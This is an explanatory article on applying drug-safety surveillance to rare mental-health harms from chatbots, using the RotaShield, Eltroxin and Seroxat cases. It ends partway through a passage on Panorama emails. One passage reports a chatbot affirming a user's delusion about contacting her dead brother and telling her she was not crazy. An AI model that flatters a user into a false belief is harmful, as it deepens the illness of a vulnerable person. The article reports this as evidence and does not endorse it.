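# Population surveillance for rare psychological harms from chatbots

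## How rare harms are found after a product is in use

Population surveillance means monitoring everyone who uses a product for harms too rare to show up in testing. Medicine has monitored drugs and vaccines this way since the 1960s, a practice called pharmacovigilance. It began after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects when pregnant women took it. The first warnings came from reports of individual infants, before any formal study. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* (2026), the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon suggests that chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, may be following a similar path. Families, clinicians and journalists have described users who broke down after long, intense conversations with a chatbot.

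The harms are delusions (false beliefs that a person holds against all evidence), mania (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy, usually with little sleep), suicidal crisis, self-harm and compulsive use. The press often calls the delusional cases "AI psychosis". In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) treat that as a provisional label, not a diagnosis, and note that the available accounts feature delusions far more than hallucinations or disordered thinking. They describe a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis who started by using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula and stopped sleeping and eating properly.

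Nobody knows how often these harms occur. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewed 119 articles and found that the rate of direct psychiatric harms remains unclear. Only seven of the articles dealt with AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh gave chatbots simulated conversations and graded their replies. The search ended in November 2025, so the review missed the first studies of patient records, but Hudon (2026) similarly concluded that there is no reliable estimate of how often these harms occur or of whether they are increasing.

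### Why testing before release misses them

A clinical trial can only reveal a harm that happens to at least one participant. If none of n participants suffers the harm, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30 people, with 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

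If each person independently has a risk p of being harmed, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher risk would make it even lower. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If there are no cases in a trial of 3,000 people, the ceiling on the true rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A company could therefore see no cases and still release a product that injures 1 in 1,000 users. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the company would most likely see no cases. The table compares this with the number of people affected if a service has 900 million weekly users.

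| True rate of the harm | Chance that a trial of 3,000 people has no case | People affected among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 9,000 |

900 million is a round number, but the scale is realistic. Hudon puts the number of generative chatbot users at more than 987 million. The number of people harmed each year also depends on the period the rate covers. If 1 in 10,000 is the risk over a year of use, the middle row means 90,000 people a year. If it is the risk over a week, the yearly number is many times larger. A trial would need 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a single case would probably look like a coincidence.

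The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and a trial with no cases is also consistent with zero risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the odd result that the rule can assign an unobserved reaction a higher frequency than it really has. The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case. A trial that never asks about mood can record no suicidal thoughts even if some participants had them.

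Chatbot testing mostly falls short of even this standard, because much of it has no human participants. Of the 29 articles that Diel and colleagues found on the use of chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested the programs on vignettes or benchmarks, in which researchers type in an invented problem and grade the answer. These tests measure how often chatbots reply badly, but not how often users are harmed. They also tend to start a new conversation each time, whereas real users bring long chat histories, and replies get worse as a conversation goes on. The review does cite a randomised trial with 981 people. But even if none of them had become psychotic, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 330, by the rule of three.

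### From a suspicion to a warning

Since trials cannot settle whether a product causes rare harms, regulators collect spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports from patients, relatives, professionals or companies that someone suffered harm after using a product. Waiting for these reports is called passive surveillance, while active surveillance means searching a defined population, such as all the patients in a health system, for cases.

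There are four main passive systems. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which it began to fold into a new platform called AEMS in March 2026. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Britain's Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), takes voluntary reports from patients, carers and health professionals. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, has pooled reports from member countries since 1968.

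At the end of 2025, VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports, FAERS 26.3 million and VAERS 2.7 million (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). Adding these figures would not give a world total, because about 11.1 million reports are in both VigiBase and FAERS.

In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman starts a new migraine drug. Two weeks later she has almost stopped sleeping, talks without pause and has spent her savings. Her doctor diagnoses mania and wonders whether the drug caused it.

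That doubt is enough to start the process, because MHRA asks only for a suspicion, not proof or even a probability. The doctor fills in a Yellow Card, and staff check that it has the minimum information, which MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance* lists as details of the patient, the reporter, the suspect medicine and the reaction. Staff then code the report, translating the reporter's words into standard terms so that "manic episode" and "high as a kite, up all night" are grouped together. FAERS and VigiBase both use MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, for this.

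The woman's husband has also sent in a report, and the hospital has told the manufacturer, which files a third. Someone has to work out that all three describe one patient. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* explains that VigiBase merges an original report and any linked follow-up into a single case, but reports that arrive by separate routes have no such link, so matching software is needed to find them. Duplicates matter most for rare harms, because a handful of reports can start an investigation. They can also mislead the public. Until May 2025, the public VAERS files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now include later reports too, and CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that the added entries concern events already on file.

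Software then compares every pairing of drug and reaction with the rest of the database. If mania is reported with the migraine drug more often than expected from the other reports, the pairing may become a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation. A signal does not prove that the drug caused the harm. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) are stricter in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. They treat a high number from the software as only a statistical output, which needs clinical review before anyone acts on it.

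In that review, physicians and pharmacists read the reports. They check whether the product's official information already lists mania, whether the reports are good enough to judge, and whether they resemble one another. The free-text narrative is the most useful part because it holds the medical history, the timing and the diagnostic work-up. Reviewers may also ask the doctor whether, for example, the woman had a manic episode at 22 or started steroids in the same week. Outside researchers often cannot make these checks because the downloadable FAERS data leave out the narratives to protect privacy.

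If the signal holds up, a confirming study, often a form of active surveillance, compares people who take the drug with people who do not for the first time. For vaccines, the CDC can investigate a signal with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which searches the medical records of large health systems. If the study finds more mania among the drug's users than among similar patients, the regulator usually adds a warning, lowers the dose or restricts who may take the drug. It rarely withdraws the drug. Many signals never get this far. The CDC says that most events in VAERS turn out, on investigation, to have no association with the vaccine.

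### Can it happen, how often, and is the product the cause?

The migraine case raises three separate questions that public argument about chatbots tends to confuse: whether a harm can happen, how common it is, and whether the product caused it. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe, after prolonged chatbot use, that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors had the chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her that she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant. The case is good evidence that such an episode can happen and that a chatbot can reinforce it, but it doesn't show how many other users are in the same position or whether she would have become ill anyway.

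The rate of a harm is a fraction, and both the numerator and the denominator are hard to measure. Counting cases for the numerator requires a case definition, which is the written criteria for whether a report counts as a case. Loose criteria can produce almost any number. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, but the survey used its own questionnaire. They also found that no scale in this field had undergone proper clinical validation. A psychiatrist who diagnosed compulsive use only in people who had lost a job or a relationship over it would surely find a far smaller share.

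The denominator of a rate is the number of people exposed, or their total time of exposure. Reporting systems seldom have it. The CDC usually does not know how many people have received a given vaccine. It names COVID-19 as the exception, because it received reliable counts of the doses during that emergency. Without a denominator, it is unclear whether a thousand reports might reflect a product's danger or just its wide use. In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus quotes the opening notice on the public AEMS dashboard, which warns that the data alone cannot establish event rates or compare them between products. Fiscus expects people to use the data that way regardless.

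Because of underreporting, the reports in the numerator include only some of the real cases, and that share can vary. MHRA's *Yellow Card* estimates that about 10% of serious reactions are reported, but this figure dates from around 2018 and may not hold for a product in the news.

Stimulated reporting, also called notoriety bias, is a rise in reports caused by publicity or an official warning rather than by more harm. The CDC notes that when people hear about a vaccine's side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a dose.

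Paying for reports could have a similar effect. In October 2026 the US health department proposed paying physicians to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. In a CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objected that this would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. The plan is not yet in force, but the effect he describes is plausible, and it would apply to any scheme that rewarded reports of chatbot harm.

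To tell whether the product caused the harm, investigators need to compare even a perfect count with the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs in comparable people who do not use the product. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a given year. Among 900 million chatbot users, that would make 180,000 episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before, because so many people do, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. Newspapers could publish many true stories about this group even if chatbots had caused none of the episodes. If the real count were 200,000, the excess of 20,000 would be the figure to investigate.

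A comparable group is hard to find because people who spend their nights talking to a chatbot may already be lonelier or more unwell than people who do not. A higher rate of illness among them could therefore predate their chatbot use. For psychosis, Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first, and think that heavy use may then make it worse. For dependence on chatbots, there is some evidence about the order of events. Diel and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

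## A rare vaccine injury found through voluntary reports

RotaShield was an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and was then killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. American doctors began giving it to infants after the FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In July 1999 the CDC asked them to stop, after VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and causes an obstruction. Later studies put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 infants, and trials usually miss harms that rare.

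CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the July 1999 report that announced the suspension, lists 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 controls in the trials. The rate was about 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated infants, which hinted at a risk, but with only six cases the difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccine caused 1 extra case per 10,000 infants, the investigators could expect only about one extra case in the whole vaccinated group, so they would have needed more infants to settle the question.

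The vaccine therefore went on sale with intussusception listed on its package insert as a possible reaction. The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines recommended watching for it, and VAERS gained a search term for it, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. This preparation matters when judging the success that followed, because doctors already had a reason to report the injury and the staff who received their reports were already looking for it.

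### Fifteen reports

VAERS received its first report of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination in December 1998, and by 2 June 1999 it had ten. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, notes that VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. X-ray imaging had confirmed all 15 cases on file by early July. Eight infants needed surgery to free the bowel, and one lost 18 centimetres of it. All the infants recovered.

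The timing of the cases was more suspicious than their number. Thirteen infants fell ill after their first dose, and twelve fell ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh day according to the CDC's list of cases. Coincidental cases would have been spread over the following weeks and months.

Reporting habits could explain part of the cluster, since doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given recently than one given months earlier. But this tendency should also have produced reports from the first two days after vaccination, and there were none. It also had not produced many reports about the other vaccines that infants receive at the same age.

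### Observed against expected

To find out whether 15 reports were too many, the CDC estimated how many cases would have followed vaccination by chance. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected cases = background rate × number of people exposed × length of the risk window

The CDC took the background rate from New York hospital records for 1991 to 1997, before the FDA licensed the vaccine. The rate was 51 admissions for intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. An infant-year is one infant followed for a year, or about 52 infants followed for a week each. The risk window was the week after each dose, so the CDC counted doses instead of infants. The manufacturer, Wyeth, estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June 1999.

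- Time at risk: 1,500,000 × 7/365 ≈ 28,800 infant-years.
- Expected cases: 28,800 × 51/100,000 ≈ 14.7.

The CDC estimated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance alone. VAERS had received 11 comparable reports, counting only infants who had their dose before 1 June and fell ill within a week. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 11/14.7, or 0.75, so there were fewer reports than expected by chance.

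The CDC's 2004 account nevertheless describes the number of reports as higher than expected after allowing for underreporting. The table shows that this conclusion depends entirely on that allowance.

| Share of real cases reported | Real cases implied by 11 reports | Ratio to 14.7 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 44 | 3.0 |

If VAERS was missing more than a quarter of the cases, there was an excess. The CDC had good reason to think VAERS was missing more than that, but it had no measurement of the share missed for this injury.

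The number of doses was also uncertain. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarises an expert workshop that used a figure of about 1 million. With that figure, the expected count falls to 9.8, slightly below the 11 reports, even without correcting for underreporting.

The deciding evidence came from two searches of hospital records, which did not rely on anyone choosing to report. One was at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health system where Wyeth was paying for a safety study as a condition of the licence. Infants there had about 5.7 times the usual rate of the injury in the week after a dose, but this estimate was based on a single case, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50.

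In Minnesota, health officials looked for every infant hospitalised with intussusception and found 18. Five had received the vaccine, three of them within the previous seven days. The seven days after each of about 53,500 doses add up to 1,026 infant-years at risk. At the New York background rate, 0.5 cases would be expected in that time, so three is nearly six times the expected number.

The CDC acknowledged that none of this was conclusive, but it was worried because three separate sources agreed. Waiting would also do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. On 16 July 1999, the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. Wyeth recalled the vaccine in October, and on 22 October the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation to use it, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*.

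### What the larger studies found

Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues ran a case-control study, reported in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001). In this kind of study, researchers start with people who have an illness and check whether they were exposed to a suspected cause more often than similar people without the illness. The team searched hospital records in 19 states and compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals. Of the sick infants, 17.2% had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the healthy ones.

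The odds of vaccination were only about 1.4 times as high among the sick infants as among the healthy ones, because most of the vaccinated infants had received their dose well outside the dangerous period. For the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7 (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). For days 3 to 7 it was 37 (12.6 to 110.1). A study that recorded only whether infants had ever been vaccinated, and not when, would have barely detected this very strong effect.

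Vaccinated infants also tended to come from better-off families, whose children already had a lower risk of intussusception. Murphy and colleagues therefore also ran a case-series analysis, which looks only at infants who had the illness and compares the rate soon after a dose with the rate at other times. This removes fixed differences between families. In days 3 to 14 after the first dose, the rate was 29.4 times as high as at other times.

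A cohort study works in the other direction, from exposure to illness. Investigators examined the records of 463,277 children in ten managed care organisations, 56,253 of whom had received RotaShield. The risk of intussusception on days 3 to 7 after the first dose was 30 times that of unvaccinated infants (confidence interval 8.8 to 104.9). The investigators had to read medical charts to get an accurate estimate, because the charts confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases identified by diagnosis codes.

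Few infants were injured even at thirty times the usual risk, because the usual risk over five days is only about 1 in 143,000 at the New York rate. Thirty times that is about 1 in 4,800. Murphy and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and the cohort study found one for every 11,073. The experts at the 2001 workshop settled on about 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. The CDC's first estimates had been higher, at 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 5,000.

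Researchers at the National Institutes of Health questioned even the lower figure. They compared total hospital admissions for intussusception before and after the vaccine's introduction. In ten states, admissions among infants had risen by only 1%, or 4% after allowing for a downward trend. The researchers suggested that the vaccine might have triggered cases that would have happened a few weeks later anyway. If so, vaccinated infants should have had unusually few cases after the first three weeks. The CDC's follow-up of the managed care infants found no such drop, and the workshop's experts considered the idea unproven.

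The small rise in admissions does not contradict the other studies. Murphy and colleagues calculated that a full national programme would have increased all cases by 28%, but only about 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine. At that coverage, the expected rise was roughly 4%, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. National totals were therefore a poor test of a vaccine that few infants had received and that was dangerous for only a few days.

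### Why so few reports were enough

Intussusception is a distinct diagnosis that imaging can confirm, and doctors at different hospitals will usually agree on whether an infant has it. Reviewers therefore spent little effort deciding which reports described real cases.

The background rate was low in the period that mattered. About 1 infant in 2,000 has an intussusception in the first year of life, but only about 1 in 100,000 has one in any given week.

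Clinics also record when they give a vaccine, so the interval between dose and illness could be counted in days. That interval was short. If the same injuries had appeared at random over the following two years, the 11 reports would not have formed a cluster and would have been lost among hundreds of coincidental cases.

In 2004, the CDC similarly said that the injury was discovered because it was unusual, came soon after vaccination, and occurred at a rate the agency's tools could detect. It said that harms with a delayed or gradual onset were harder to evaluate.

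### How many cases go unreported

The share of real cases that reaches a reporting system is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has a full list of cases. For RotaShield, however, there were other lists, and *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues, 2001) compared them using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

Suppose a search of hospital records finds 60 cases and a reporting system holds 40, with 30 cases on both lists. The reporting system includes 30 of the 60 hospital cases, or half. If it includes half of all cases, the true total is 80. The two lists together contain 70 different cases, so 10 would be missing from both.

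Verstraeten and colleagues linked VAERS to the case-control and cohort studies, matching infants by birth date, sex, state, and dates of vaccination and diagnosis. They found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had captured 47%. The simple version of the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because a severely ill infant is probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too high.

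The 47% must also include reports that arrived after the suspension made the news. It represents about 40 of the 84 cases, but VAERS had only 15 reports from the entire country in early July, so it had received reports of fewer than one in five of the cases at the time of the alarm. By the end of December, it had 112 reports of illnesses that began before mid-August, and medical records confirmed 95 of them. Publicity had increased reporting, but most of the new reports described real intussusceptions.

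For other injuries, the share of cases reported varies widely. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues studied anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. They divided the number of reports per million doses by the number of cases per million doses found in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the CDC's network of medical records. The table adds two older estimates that they cite.

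| Injury | Vaccine | Share reported to VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal influenza | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 pandemic influenza | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2009 pandemic influenza, civilian men aged 17–44 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2009 pandemic influenza, military men aged 17–44 | 55% |
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |

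The two groups of men had the same vaccine and the same illness. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the gap, though there were only five military reports and eight civilian ones. Health agencies had also promoted VAERS heavily during the 2009 pandemic, which may be why it captured so much more anaphylaxis then than after ordinary flu vaccines. Reporting may also be low because a neurologist who treats Guillain-Barré syndrome doesn't know that the patient had a flu shot a month earlier.

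Drug reactions seem to go unreported more often. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many reached a reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

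Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives an unreliable estimate of the number of cases. If 6% of reactions are reported, each report represents about 17 cases. But the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's range runs from 2% to 18%, which means each report could represent anywhere from 50 cases to fewer than 6, a ninefold difference. Applying the factor of 17 to the 112 RotaShield reports would give about 1,900 cases, while the capture-recapture estimate is about 240.

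No single factor could correct for underreporting, because people report severe injuries more than mild ones and may report more when a product is new or in the news. The factor for RotaShield fell sharply between July and December 1999. Multiplying the reports also scales up the coincidental cases along with those the product caused, so it cannot replace a comparison with the background rate.

### How chatbot harms compare

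Chatbot harms mostly lack the conditions that made RotaShield's injury easy to find. No scan confirms a delusion or a manic episode. A death by suicide is easier to confirm, but people who have never used a chatbot also die by suicide.

Background cases complicate the same calculation for psychosis or suicide, even though the illustrative rate of 2 first psychotic episodes per 10,000 people a year is lower than the rate of intussusception in infants. The RotaShield calculation counted only cases in the week after each dose, which excluded most background cases. If someone talks to a chatbot every day, any episode in the year will follow recent use, so a short window excludes none of them.

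The interval can also be long and hard to define. The man who came to believe he had invented a groundbreaking formula did so over three weeks, and no single conversation could count as the dose. A psychiatrist who sees such a patient may have only the family's memory of when the heavy use began. Chatbot companies could help, since their records can show when each conversation took place.

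## Reports that followed the news: thyroxine in New Zealand and paroxetine in Britain

The publicity about RotaShield mostly brought in reports of real cases, which medical records could confirm. Tiredness, low mood and suicidal thoughts are much harder to confirm, and many people have them without taking any medicine.

Publicity can raise the number of reports in three ways. Some people had a side effect earlier and learn from the publicity what caused it or where to report it. Others have an unrelated illness and start to blame the product. Expecting a side effect can also cause one, which doctors call the nocebo effect. All three groups have real symptoms and believe what they write, so a reviewer may not be able to tell their reports apart.

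In New Zealand in 2008, publicity about the thyroid medicine thyroxine set off a surge of reports that was mostly misleading. In Britain in 2002, a television programme about the antidepressant paroxetine drew thousands of responses, which contained information that the regulator had overlooked in its own files.

### The same drug in a new tablet

About 70,000 New Zealanders take thyroxine, a hormone that replaces what an underactive thyroid gland fails to make. In 2007 the government approved and funded only one brand, Eltroxin, made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). That year GSK moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the inactive ingredients, which altered the tablet's size and markings. The thyroxine itself was identical and came from the same Austrian plant, according to *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) by Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator.

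The Centre for Adverse Reactions Monitoring (CARM), which collects New Zealand's spontaneous reports, had received 14 reports about thyroxine in about 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change.

| Date | Reports about the new tablet |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | First report |
| Mid-June 2008 | About 40 so far; newspapers and television take up the story |
| 8 July 2008 | 294 so far, 251 of them since the coverage began |
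| September 2008 | 492 in the month, the peak |
| October 2008 | 177 in the month; the government approves two other brands |
| November 2008 | 21 in the month |

Patients already had reasons to be distrustful. Pharmac, the agency that decides which medicines the government funds, had recently restricted a breast cancer drug. The new tablet cost more than the old one, but many people assumed it was another attempt to save money. Rumours spread online that the tablets came from India or contained monosodium glutamate. A pharmacist from the small town of Temuka said on television that patients' symptoms always disappeared when they changed brand.

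Reports were most common where coverage was heaviest. Auckland, where the media paid the story little attention, had about 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. Bay of Plenty, Canterbury and Southland, where local newspapers covered it extensively, had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports.

- Auckland: 16/31 ≈ 0.52 times its share of the population.
- The three heavily covered regions: 41/22 ≈ 1.86 times their share.
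- Ratio per head: 1.86/0.52 ≈ 3.6.

These figures are per head of the whole population, not per thyroxine user. A region with more older women would have more users, but is unlikely to have 3.6 times as many per head. Southland's reports also came in a burst. The region accounted for 54 of the first 294 reports. In Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change* (July 2008), CARM's director, Michael Tatley, attributed this excess to the local newspaper. Southland supplied only 8 of the next 282 reports that CARM processed, according to figures in his September update, also published by Medsafe.

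The regional gap shows that coverage drove reporting, but not which regions reported more accurately. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, argue that side effects normally go unreported and that the media helped patients to correct this. If they are right, Auckland was reporting too few side effects.

### What television did to the symptoms

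In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before and the month after each of three television bulletins. The median daily number of reported adverse events rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first bulletin, from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and from 12 to 15.5 after the third, though the third difference could easily be chance. The symptoms named on air increased more than the total after the first bulletin, and they were the only ones to increase significantly after the second. If coverage had only reminded people that they could report, all symptoms should have increased by about the same proportion.

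Faasse and colleagues had no comparison group, and journalists may have named symptoms that were already becoming common complaints. A patient whose eye pain was caused by the tablets might also have made the connection only after hearing about it on television. But a laboratory experiment suggests that patients wrongly blamed the tablets for some symptoms. Faasse (2012), in *Adverse Events Following a Medication Change*, gave volunteers only placebo tablets. Those who switched to a supposedly generic version attributed more side effects to the tablets than those who did not switch.

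Adverse reaction reports also rose after news coverage of a psychiatric drug in New Zealand. In 2017 Pharmac moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers ran critical stories in early 2018, and television followed from September. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that CARM received an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage and 79 a month during the television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

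MacKrill and colleagues treat the increase as a nocebo effect, but they counted reports, not suicidal thoughts. Many people who take antidepressants have such thoughts because they are depressed, and some may have started to report them. Reports of symptoms that the bulletins had not mentioned also rose steeply, with dizziness going from 0.2 to 7 reports a month. The safest conclusion is that a few television items can multiply reports of a serious psychological harm without any change in how often it occurs.

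A surge in reports can also overwhelm a reporting system. The inactive ingredients in Levothyrox, France's thyroxine tablet, changed in 2017. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of the year's total for all medicines, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Staff at the Nice reporting centre reviewed 1,544 patient reports from that year, and all but 172 were about Levothyrox.

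### Whether the tablets harmed anyone

GSK retested every batch it had supplied to New Zealand, and a government laboratory tested them independently. Both found the right amount of thyroxine and no excess of impurities. Medsafe also asked for information from the 30 or so countries that used the same tablet. Some had seen a small increase in reports, but none had seen one close to the size of New Zealand's.

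Before the launch, GSK had compared the new tablet with an older version in 36 healthy volunteers. Each took six tablets of one version in a single dose, then six of the other more than five weeks later. Regulators accept two versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. After subtracting the thyroxine that the volunteers' own bodies made, total absorption was about 5% lower with the new tablet, and the interval of 82% to 98% was within the limits. The peak level was about 11% lower, and its interval of 77% to 89% extended below the 80% limit. Medsafe accepted the result because thyroxine stays in the body for days, so the peak level matters little.

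The study had other weaknesses as evidence about patients. The volunteers were aged 20 to 40 and took no regular medicines, while the average patient in CARM's reports was 61. The comparison tablet was a version approved in New Zealand in 1981 and still sold in Europe, apparently not the Canadian-made tablet patients had been taking.

Jackie Blue, an opposition MP, raised another objection in *Why didn't alarm bells ring over Eltroxin results* (2008). Almost 25% of the volunteers (about nine people) had an adverse event on the new tablet, compared with 8% (about three) on the old one. If these were twelve different people, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Medsafe says a study of this size cannot compare side effects. That is fair, but it also means the study could not rule out a difference.

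Some patients probably did react to the change. Thyroxine has a narrow margin between too little and too much, and as many as 5% of patients might have noticed a stronger or weaker effect. That would be 3,500 of the 70,000 patients, more than twice the number of reports. Tatley's September update lists 37 reports of raised thyroid-stimulating hormone, a sign that the body is getting too little thyroxine. In 92 reports the patient improved after stopping the new tablet, and in 30 the symptoms came back when the patient restarted it. These patients knew which tablet they were taking, so expectation could have caused both changes. But expectation cannot have raised the hormone levels in the 37 reports, and television coverage cannot explain the 40 or so reports that came before it, which already outnumbered those of the previous 30 years.

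Similar complaints have proved well founded elsewhere. British patients reported that Teva's thyroxine worked less well than other brands. In 2012 an expert commission advised suspending Teva's 100-microgram tablet, which also had manufacturing problems, according to the MHRA. Teva had to reformulate it. The review *Hypothyroidism* describes a shortage in the Netherlands that forced patients to change brand. Blood tests showed signs of overdose in 24% to 63% of those who switched at the same dose. Another study of brand switching found no change in hormone levels, so the effect probably depends on the brands.

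Blood tests could have separated many of the real cases from the others. But in Scoop's *Media statement*, from September 2008, Medsafe said most reports had arrived without test results. Hormone levels could not have explained all the reported symptoms, because about half, such as eye pain, headache and itching, are not typical of thyroid trouble.

In 2009, New Zealand's health ministry asked Britain's MHRA to independently review how Medsafe had approved the tablet and responded to the reports. The MHRA concluded that Medsafe had acted appropriately, according to Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* (2013). The MHRA was not asked to judge whether the tablets had made anyone ill.

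The way the surge ended suggests that most of the reports were misleading. Reports fell sharply once patients had a choice of brands, although Medsafe acknowledged in a release on Scoop that neither new brand had adequate evidence of equivalence. By June 2009 reports were almost down to their old level, even though about 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new Eltroxin. This is not conclusive, since the people who reacted badly could have been among the other 20% or could have had their doses adjusted. But if the tablet had caused most of the symptoms, some of the tens of thousands still taking it should have kept reporting them.

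### Secrets of Seroxat

Paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat, is an SSRI antidepressant. British family doctors wrote about 4.7 million prescriptions for it in 2001. On 13 October 2002 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast "Secrets of Seroxat", which covered withdrawal symptoms and the possibility that the drug made some people violent or suicidal. About 4.4 million people watched, and the BBC received about 65,000 phone calls and 1,374 emails.

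*Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) analysed the emails. Its four authors were not neutral, because two were BBC journalists, the BBC had paid the other two £1,390 each, and Charles Medawar had been in dispute with the regulator for years. The emails came from viewers of a programme about harm, so they were not a representative sample.

Medawar and colleagues therefore compared the emails with 862 messages posted on Medawar's website before the broadcast. In both sets, the most distinctive complaint was a feeling of electric shocks in the head when people missed doses or tried to stop. Visitors to the website could read one another's accounts, so the descriptions may have spread between them. But some users had developed symptoms after forgetting their tablets or running out, and many had not suspected the drug until they found the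 site, so expectation is a poor explanation for symptoms that started before they knew of any link. Of the emails that were positive about paroxetine, 40% still described significant withdrawal problems.

Some users had told their doctors, who said their anxiety was returning or the tablets could not be responsible. Others had gone to hospital and had scans or treatment for ear infections, strokes and other conditions. The official patient leaflet mentioned only "tingling sensations" and said the tablets were not addictive.

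The emails also described suicidal and violent feelings that rarely appeared on Yellow Cards, which only health professionals could submit at the time.

| Event | Panorama emails | Yellow Cards, 1992 to July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 13 | 21 |
| Attempted suicide | 47 | 49 |
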